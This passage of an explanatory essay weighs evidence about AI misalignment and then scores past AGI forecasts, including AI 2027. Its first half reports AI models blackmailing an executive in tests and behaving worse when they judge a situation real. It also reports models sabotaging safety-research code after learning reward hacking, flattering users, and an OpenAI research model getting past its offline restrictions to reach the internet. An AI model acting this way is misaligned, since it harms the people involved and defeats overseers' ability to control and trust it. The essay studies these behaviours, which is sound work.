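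The researchers also removed the threat of replacement, the conflict of goals, or both. Either one alone was enough to make some models resort to blackmail, but the models almost never misbehaved when both were removed. So the blackmail was a response to the situation, not random error. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these models score well on ordinary safety tests and misbehaved only when they had autonomy and conflicting goals.

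The scenario was contrived. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) note in *Lessons from a Chimp* that, by Anthropic's own account, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026) on his blog, later said the point was to have results for policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people". But contrived tests can be useful. Engineers drive cars into concrete blocks to learn what happens to the passengers, and the results don't show how often drivers hit concrete. Likewise, the 96% is the rate in one scenario and doesn't show how often AI agents in offices would behave this way.

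Summerfield and colleagues also suspect that the models were only playing a part. They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly, which is no evidence of how he behaves outside the theatre. But an actor knows when he is on stage, while an email agent receives only text, and a real company's emails look much like an invented company's. If an agent with a real account plays the blackmailer, a real person gets the threat. The comparison is reassuring only if models can tell a test from real work and behave better when the work is real.

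To investigate this, Anthropic's researchers told Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested, and in 55.1% of those where it wrote that the situation was real. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the actor comparison. The result isn't conclusive, because the researchers didn't assign runs to the two groups, and whatever made the model suspicious may also have made it cautious. Summerfield and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may only partly reflect what determines its answer. They also doubt that being able to label transcripts as tests means a model knows when it is being tested itself. Similarly, a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without being able to detect whether its own computer is indoors.

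Even without any awareness in the human sense, recognising tests can distort the results. Suppose that a model treats a share *q* of test runs as tests, and that Anthropic's two rates apply. Then

measured rate = *q* × 6.5% + (1 − *q*) × 55.1%

If *q* rises from 10% to 90%, the measured rate falls from about 50% to about 11%, even though the model behaves as before whenever it believes the situation is real. More capable models will probably be better at recognising tests, so a falling rate is ambiguous unless researchers also measure *q*.

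### The lesson from ape-language research

Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Her trainers, who were raising her like a child, were impressed, but she may have been signing separately for the water and the bird. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped for similar results with a chimpanzee called Nim, reviewed recordings of the sessions and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. After he published this in 1979, the field lost its funding.

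"Lessons from a Chimp" argues that research on AI scheming shares several faults with earlier research on ape language. It relies on anecdotes, uses too few control conditions, has no agreed theory of what would count as scheming, and credits models with beliefs and desires. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker online and falsely told him it was blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing. A study of cheating at chess defined "hacks" to include unexpected moves because they might be meant to confuse the opponent, but bad players also make unexpected moves.

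Summerfield and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers tell a model to finish a set of problems and also to let itself be shut down, and it sometimes carries on with the problems. They compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. Nobody would call the model a threat to humanity if it wavered between the desserts, but the instructions conflict in the same way. Whether an agent is confused or determined makes no difference to an office that needs to stop it, but it matters for forecasting, because confusion about instructions tends to decrease as models improve, while determination to finish a task may increase.

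They don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models, and they admit that chimpanzees, unlike AI models, were not becoming more capable every few months. They also say that their criticisms don't apply to every study. The blackmail experiment had control conditions, so the objections to its scenario and wording are stronger than the complaint about missing controls.

### How narrow training spreads

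Summerfield and colleagues praise an early 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues for carefully testing when a harmful behaviour generalises. Betley's team trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. Then they asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while the newly trained model gave them about 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave people. Its rate was about 6% on a longer list of questions fixed before the test.

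In the control conditions, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same kind of insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So insecure code alone did not cause the change, which apparently depended on the assistant harming someone who trusted it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, reports that the effect was most pronounced in GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen coding models.

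Nobody had threatened the model or given it a dramatic role, which answers the main objection to the blackmail study. But developers would not normally train a model on nothing but sabotaged code. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid showed that a more ordinary cause could have a similar effect. They gave a model documents about how to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned reward hacking, and at about the same time it began to behave worse on other kinds of tests. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to undermine the work in 12% of runs.

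The researchers repeated the training with an instruction saying that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model cheated as much as before, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. As with the security class, the same action had much milder effects when it no longer implied bad intentions. The researchers also tried ordinary safety training on the model trained without this instruction. It then behaved well in chat-like conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent, so a developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

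### Alien or human

Anthropic's *persona selection model* would explain these results. According to this theory, a model learns from human text to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. persona-garden-patch's *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*, a summary of the theory, explains that secretly sabotaging a user's code is what a malicious character would do, so training a model to do it strengthens that character, along with its other traits. Writing insecure code for a class, by contrast, is something a patient teacher might do. *The persona selection model*, a longer version, acknowledges that language models are built and trained very differently from people, but calls their behaviour "shockingly human-like".

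Anthropic explains the blackmail similarly. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that the company mainly blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. This explanation supports Barnett and colleagues over Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of alien drives.

OpenAI's chief scientist is less sure that human traits will carry over to AI. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes AI as an intellect that people don't fully understand. According to 新智元's Chinese account of the essay, *OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智 全人类都要刹车了* (2026), he reasons that machine intelligence comes from a process quite unlike human evolution, so people can't assume that it follows human morality or extends good principles to new cases as a person would. He considers rewarding good behaviour in training effective but fragile, because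 it depends on the situations the training covers.

One experiment suggests that AI systems resemble humans in some ways and are alien in others. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes how researchers used Betley and colleagues' insecure code to make a version of GPT-4.1 misaligned, then had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model became misaligned too. The trait it acquired, malice, is familiar in humans, but it spread in an alien way, since people don't become malicious by studying a malicious person's lists of numbers.

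The two readings predict different things for later systems. If models mostly select from human characters, their new faults should have human precedents and appear in combinations that fit one kind of person, and developers should be able to reduce them with better examples of good character. This prediction becomes less secure as training relies more on reinforcement learning on tasks and less on human text. If the alien reading is right, some faults will have no human precedent, and models will stop behaving well in situations unlike those in training. Later systems could be unsafe under either reading, since the human characters in the training text include many tyrants.

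### Whether stronger models behave better

Anthropic has tried training its models on better examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that agentic misalignment was one of several problems the company found when it first assessed a model family's alignment during training. According to Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test.

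A developer can easily get a perfect score by training a model on the test. Anthropic says it instead settled on training examples that were less like the test, in which a user, not the AI, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or undermining oversight. If the model learned from these examples how to behave when it faces such a choice itself, it learned something more general than the answer to one test.

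Outside researchers have since checked a wider range of situations. In *AM-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 35 scenarios set in seven industries, from finance to healthcare. In each scenario, an agent doing routine office work comes across a threat to its operation, goals or resources, and an opportunity to misbehave. They took the categories of threat from the theory of instrumental convergence and left out the urgent deadlines used in earlier tests. They ran each of ten models 25 times on every scenario, then repeated the runs without the threat, without the opportunity, or without both. The table gives the percentage of runs with misbehaviour for eight of the models.

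| Model | Threat and opportunity | Opportunity only | Threat only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5 | 20.2 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3 | 18.1 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6 | 35.1 | 14.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 0.3 |

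The last column is the kind of control condition that Summerfield and colleagues asked for, and it shows that the agents rarely misbehaved for no reason. OpenAI's larger and newer models did better than its smaller and older ones, and Anthropic's newer model did better than its predecessor, but Google's stronger model did worse than its weaker one. Results varied far more between companies than between models from the same company, which suggests that a developer's training methods matter more than capability. A forecaster who had tested only Claude or only Gemini would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about AI in general.

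The results are also mixed for instrumental convergence, which implies that threats should increase misbehaviour. They did for both Gemini models, but GPT-5.4 mini and nano misbehaved slightly more often without a threat. Perhaps small models misbehave whenever they have the opportunity, threatened or not. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of runs, but only 30% of runs included reasoning in which it recognised the threat, the opportunity and the impropriety, and justified its actions. It therefore misbehaved without spelling all this out in at least about a quarter of runs. That looks more like carelessness than scheming, although a model need not write down everything that influences it.

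Zhang and colleagues used another AI model to judge the runs. Its judgments closely matched a human expert's on a sample of 105, but it sometimes misread neutral phrases as malicious, so differences of a point or two mean little. They tried to keep models from recognising the scenarios as tests by never stating the threat or the opportunity outright, but Sonnet 4.6's very low rates could still be partly because it was good at recognising tests.

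Other studies support the view that capability does not by itself prevent misbehaviour. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) reports misbehaviour rates between 22% and 98% in mainstream models. Versions of DeepSeek and Qwen trained to reason at length deceived less often than the standard versions, but their rate of open violations rose to around 80%. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), updates the original blackmail study, which Lynch also led. It describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. These case studies show that such failures still happen, but not how often.

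Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how consistent models' errors are, which bears on whether future failures will look like plots or accidents. They divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues gave several models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance rather than bias. A thermometer that always reads 2 degrees too high has a bias of 2 and no variance, while one that reads 2 degrees too high or too low at random has no bias and a variance of 4. Both have a mean squared error of 4, but only the first is wrong in a consistent direction, as a model that steadily pursued the wrong goal would be. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time it was asked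 one question about being disconnected.

Hägele and colleagues found that larger models became more consistent on easy questions but often less consistent on hard ones, though they call the latter trend noisy. They expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The results are good evidence against the idea that more intelligence always means more single-minded planning. But the models they used to study the effect of size had at most 32 billion parameters, and larger models still made fewer errors overall. They also measured the share of error that is random, so if total error shrinks enough, a system can become better at carrying out a long plan even while its remaining errors become more random.

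### What happened in use

Incidents outside the laboratory are not open to the objection that researchers set up the situation to produce the behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and ChatGPT began to flatter people excessively, praising bad ideas and encouraging rash decisions. The company withdrew the update within days. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and people tend to like agreement. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with some users. A few expert testers felt that something was off, but the company had no specific test for flattery.

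This incident is useful to forecasters because the cause is known and likely to persist. Companies will keep wanting users to like their products, and a more capable model would presumably be better at pleasing people without their noticing.

Programmers who used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 found that it sometimes wrote code that passed their tests but didn't do the job, a behavior called reward hacking. Training encourages this wherever the automatic grading has a gap. Better grading would reduce it, but a stronger model may find gaps that people have missed.

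In the most serious incident, on September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline got around the company's restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case, the argument for why the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch successful attempts. OpenAI stopped that training run and then suspended all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company had also paused some training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment.

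In *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, a newsletter essay critical of the companies, Sam (2026) describes two common reactions to this year's incidents. Some people see embarrassingly poor network security, and others see models that are about to slip out of control. Both can be right, because a breach takes both weak security and a model that tries to get past it. But the September incident happened during an ordinary search task, and nothing published about it indicates that the model had an aim of its own. It probably kept looking for a way to do what it had been told.

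That explanation is only mildly comforting, since customers pay for agents that don't give up. A week later OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. So the improvement in this respect from GPT-5.6 Sol to the original Astra did not simply continue.

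### Incidents without a denominator

Calculating a rate of incidents requires knowing how many times something similar could have happened, and outsiders rarely know that number. For example, they don't know how many research models found a weakness in OpenAI's restrictions and did not exploit it, and OpenAI can count only the incidents it detects. Uneven disclosure also distorts the count, because people share strange conversations rather than dull ones, and a company that publishes ten incidents may simply be more honest than one that publishes none.

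Even when the total number of runs is known, how often a model cheats can depend heavily on the tasks it is given. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and in about 30% on another, where it could see the program that calculated its score.

Barnett and colleagues rightly argue that uneventful use is also evidence. Every day millions of people use AI systems in situations absent from the training data, often with new tools, and hardly ever catch them plotting. They also argue that bizarre inputs designed to make a model misbehave are a poor guide to the future, because there is no reason to expect that advanced systems will mostly receive such inputs.

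Statistics can show how much the quiet cases are worth. If each conversation has an independent probability *p* of a serious failure, the probability of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives, for large *n*,

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a system has a million conversations without a failure, its true failure rate is very unlikely to be above about three in a million. That would be an excellent record for most purposes, but OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users. At that rate, it could see up to 3,600 failures a week if each user had only one conversation.

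The calculation also applies only to failures that somebody would notice, and to conversations like those in the sample. A bank that has employed a cashier for ten years has good evidence that she won't steal from the till, but less evidence about what she would do with the code to the vault. Most chatbot users ask for recipes, homework help or a polite email, and give the model no chance to gain anything by misbehaving. A thousand runs without a noticed failure, by agents with access to a company's accounts, would give forecasters better evidence about AGI than a million such conversations.

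El Louadi cites no measurement to support his claim that the rate of catastrophic failures has fallen by orders of magnitude year after year. He also wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed misalignment in a superintelligent system, which was true because no such system existed.

### Reasons to extend the findings

To extend a finding to far more capable systems, a researcher has to identify its cause and explain why that cause would remain. Identifying the cause requires experiments that remove the suspected cause and change nothing else, as Betley and MacDiarmid and their colleagues did when they presented the same behaviour as acceptable. Training on users' approval will probably remain because it is commercially useful, and so will training for persistence. Imitation of science-fiction villains is a weaker basis for a forecast, because developers can give models other examples,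 as Anthropic did.

A forecaster can also test the step one model at a time, by predicting, before anyone has run the next model, how often it will misbehave in new situations. Several accurate predictions in a row, for models from different companies, would be much better evidence than another vivid incident. The predictions would have to cover tasks that the models can't distinguish from real work, or the results might only reflect that the models had become better at recognizing tests.

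OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It concedes that these safety arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

Aircraft engineers have an advantage here. They can test a small model in a wind tunnel because they know what has to match for the air to flow in the same way, a quantity called the Reynolds number:

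Re = speed × length × air density / viscosity

To match the Reynolds number of a full-size aircraft in the same air, a one-tenth scale model in a wind tunnel needs ten times the airspeed. If that speed is impractical or introduces other effects, engineers know they have to correct the result. Nobody has found a corresponding number for AI, so researchers can't yet say which features a present AI model must share with a far more capable one for its behaviour to carry over.

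## How past forecasts about AI turned out

Without such a rule, people have to rely partly on forecasters' judgment about AGI. Researchers have made predictions about AI with specific dates since the 1950s, and enough of those dates have passed to show how good that judgment has been.

### How to score a forecast

The most common measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

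Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

| Forecast | Score, since it happened | Score if it had not |
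|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.0005 |
| Domain experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Someone who said 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a score of 0.21 if she says 30%, and 0.30 if she says it is impossible (lower is better). But a single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, because an event with a true probability of 2.3% still happens sometimes. Scorers therefore average over many questions.

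To be scored, a forecast needs a probability, a deadline and an event that people on both sides would recognise. "AI will soon transform medicine" has none of these. Even a precise forecast may be too easy to be informative. For example, predicting every year that chipmakers would release new chips would have been right every time. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Whether that 48% hit rate is good depends on how surprising the predictions were.

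### Twenty years away

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The forecast was specific enough to check, and it was wrong. He and Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match 39 years after that prediction.

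Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known critic of early AI researchers, wrote in 1965 that chess programs played poorly and that one had lost to a ten-year-old. Two years later, the program Mac Hack beat him. He insisted that he had only described the programs of the day and had not predicted that they would stay bad. Because he had given no date or standard of play, his opponents could not prove otherwise.

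In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They reported that experts contradicted one another, and that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. They also reported that people most often predicted AI would arrive 15 to 25 years in the future.

The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the two had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model or an argument, but they took it to record whether the person was an expert. Five people, including I. J. Good and Rodney Brooks, therefore appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong then sorted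 the predictions by who had made them.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but the groups look different. AGI researchers may know more than the rest, or they may have chosen the field because they already expected AGI soon. Every group except the last tended to predict a date 10 to 25 years away. Such a date is convenient because it is near enough to interest an audience but far enough away that nobody will check it for a while. This pattern is a reason to discount such dates, but it isn't evidence that AGI is always far off. If people always predict AGI in twenty years, most of them will be wrong, but those who say it twenty years before AGI arrives will be right.

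Long-range technology forecasts have a mixed record. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely to appear by the end of the century. Richard Albright published a study of the list in 2002, in which a panel of judges accepted fewer than half of the forecasts as good and timely. The judges accepted about 80% of those about computers and communications, probably because those fields had steady trends that Kahn and Wiener could extend.

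Kahn and Wiener numbered their predictions, which made them easy to count. Most futurists write essays, so a scorer has to decide which sentences are predictions. If she picks the ones people still quote, she will mostly get predictions that were strikingly right or absurdly wrong.

### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments avoid that problem because the organisers fix the questions in advance. The 2022 tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions about threats to humanity. When the Forecasting Research Institute analysed the results, 38 of the questions had resolved, including four about AI benchmarks. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

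| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more, but both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. So the participants had no general bias against new technology, and a critic can't assume that experts always overestimate progress in their own field.

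Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group did better on average than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. Predicting no change does well when many questions are about rare disasters that don't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still wasn't clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

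The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. They found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of the risk of extinction. This gave no reason to favour the long-term forecasts of either the people who feared AI or the people who didn't.

A later survey covered people who believed more strongly in rapid progress. Early in 2025, 421 people, mostly followers of the website AI Digest, predicted the state of AI at the end of that year. Half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts and the results.

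| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

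These forecasts of benchmark scores were good, and much better than the superforecasters' in 2022, though the respondents were looking only a year ahead. Their forecasts about money and public opinion were less accurate, too high on one and too low on the other.

Respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Epoch AI suggests this is because two people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about how much those scores mean. Results like these therefore can't show which of them is right about AGI.

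### A scenario written in 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Daniel Kokotajlo published the essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. He described what he thought would happen in 2022, then what would most plausibly follow in 2023, and so on for five years. OpenAI hired him a year later. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project.

Kokotajlo discussed the results with the editor Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He had expected models to write "notes to self" before answering, which is roughly how reasoning models now work. He had also expected that several copies of a model would check one another's work, that the United States and China would fight over chips, and that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. He told Collier he had simply asked what the obvious next step was for the technology of the time, and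 had been lucky with the exact years.

He wrongly predicted that AI would make propaganda so effective that Americans would split into separate online worlds by 2026, each with its own technology. He also thought developers would train agents by having them play games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research instead. And he expected new factories to end the chip shortage in 2024.

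An outside reader graded the scenario's first three years in *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025).

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Of Kokotajlo's predictions, 54% were fully right, with the share falling from 78% for the first year to 44% for the third. The grader gave 2 points for a correct prediction and 1 for a near miss, and reported an average of 1.43, though the counts in the table give 1.34. Another team had used the same scale to score the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose predictions looked 36 years ahead on average, and gave him 0.82. The comparison favors Kokotajlo because it is much easier to predict three years ahead than 36.

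The grading was also subjective, done in about an hour and mostly by intuition. The grader considered the prediction that hype about AI would begin to fade in 2024 one of the worst, but a commenter thought it was completely right. The number of predictions is also uncertain. The grader first found 33. A language model, o3-mini, listed 29, of which the grader accepted 23, including two that the grader had overlooked.

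A larger problem is that people noticed the essay because it turned out well. If a thousand people had written scenarios in 2021, the best one would look impressive even if everyone had been guessing. I think that explains only part of Kokotajlo's success, since he got a sequence of related developments right and most people who wrote about AI in 2021 weren't close. The forecasts he made after he became known are a fairer test, because readers were paying attention to them before anyone could check them.

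### AI 2027

The sequel, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025 and immediately drew a large audience. Kokotajlo's co-authors included Eli Lifland, who ranked first in a forecasting programme run by the think tank RAND, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. They wrote it the same way as the 2021 essay, but supported it with numerical models. In the story, AI systems take over programming early in 2027, speed up research, and become superintelligent by the end of the year.

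For the main developments in *AI 2027*, Eli Lifland and his coauthors wrote what they considered most likely, and then they had to make up details. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they forced themselves to specify what the AI systems' goals would be, and gave the answer they chose a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Such a story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it has ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. It therefore makes more sense to grade each prediction separately than to grade the whole story as right or wrong.

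Critics concentrated on the model that predicted when AI would replace human programmers. One version extended METR's time-horizon trend, and in many of its runs each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

*d* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = *d* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*d*

With *d* = 5, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months whether AI systems start with a horizon of an hour or a second, so measurements of what current models can do hardly affect the date. Cotra's point about dividing up long projects would support the general shape, but not the figure of 10%, on which the date depends heavily. A published graph also contained an error. By early 2026, time horizons at 80% success had grown at 1.04 times the pace intended for the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph.

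Kokotajlo and Lifland have changed their forecasts many times. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the year by which each of them saw a 50% chance of AGI, meaning AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
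| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

AI 2027, published in April 2025, presented 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI to arrive. The most likely year can come well before the date by which the chance reaches 50%, if many later years are also possible. Several newspapers reported in early 2026 that a confident prediction of AGI in 2027 had been postponed, an understandable mistake given the title, but AI 2027 had never made such a prediction.

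The forecast dates moved later during 2025, partly because of corrections to the model behind them. A new model replaced it in December and put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the old one had. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the difference to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before that point.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, events the scenario placed 20 months after publication would take about 31 months. The project averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. In August 2026 the project put the pace at 70–90%. The same update acknowledged that the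 scenario was clearly wrong to predict that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI companies into one national project by the middle of the year.

By then, forecast timelines were getting shorter again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, because time horizons were growing faster than expected and large numbers of programmers were paying for coding agents.

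The biggest change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that AI would replace the researchers before 2029.

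Their main evidence was METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, perhaps 80% of it due to AI. From this they calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7 (2^0.8). Their model had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. They shortened their forecasts because AI seemed to be helping more with research, less than a year after lengthening them because they expected it to help less.

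Forecasters ought to change their minds when something they gave a 4% chance happens. But at 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.3^0.8, or about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues had used 1.2 in one of their calculations for the previous May, so in that case almost nothing would have changed. Because of Anthropic's redactions, they also had to accept much of METR's estimate without being able to check it.

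Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought the update should have come months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their progress. The forecast for 2027 will be easy to score in about a year if companies don't pause and if they tell outsiders what their systems can do.

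### Walls, radiologists and code

Critics of AI have made fewer dated predictions than enthusiasts, so fewer of their predictions can be proved wrong. In March 2022 Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that larger networks would not become reliable and that the field needed to combine them with symbolic methods. Three months later Google's Minerva model scored about 50% on the MATH benchmark, where the best result a year before had been about 7%. In November 2024 Marcus said it was now confirmed that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns. Within weeks OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark from 2% to about 24%.

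Both statements were badly wrong as forecasts of how much AI would improve. Marcus can answer that he meant only making models bigger, and that o3's gains came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. This is a fair reading of the 2024 claim. But most readers took it to mean that AI progress was about to slow down. A critic who means something narrower should state which score he expects to stay low, and until when.

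At the start of 2025, Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage by the end of the year. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this as correct and finds that at most one task was within reach. The same list includes failed predictions by two optimists. Victor Taelin, a programmer, had offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have AGI by the end of 2025. Aidan McLau had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve in 2025 a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, which earned him a Brier score of 0.36. AI systems helped to solve two of these problems in 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis, so he was right except about the timing.

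The most famous overoptimistic forecast came from Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He had drawn a conclusion about a whole profession from a claim about what a program could do, but radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility.

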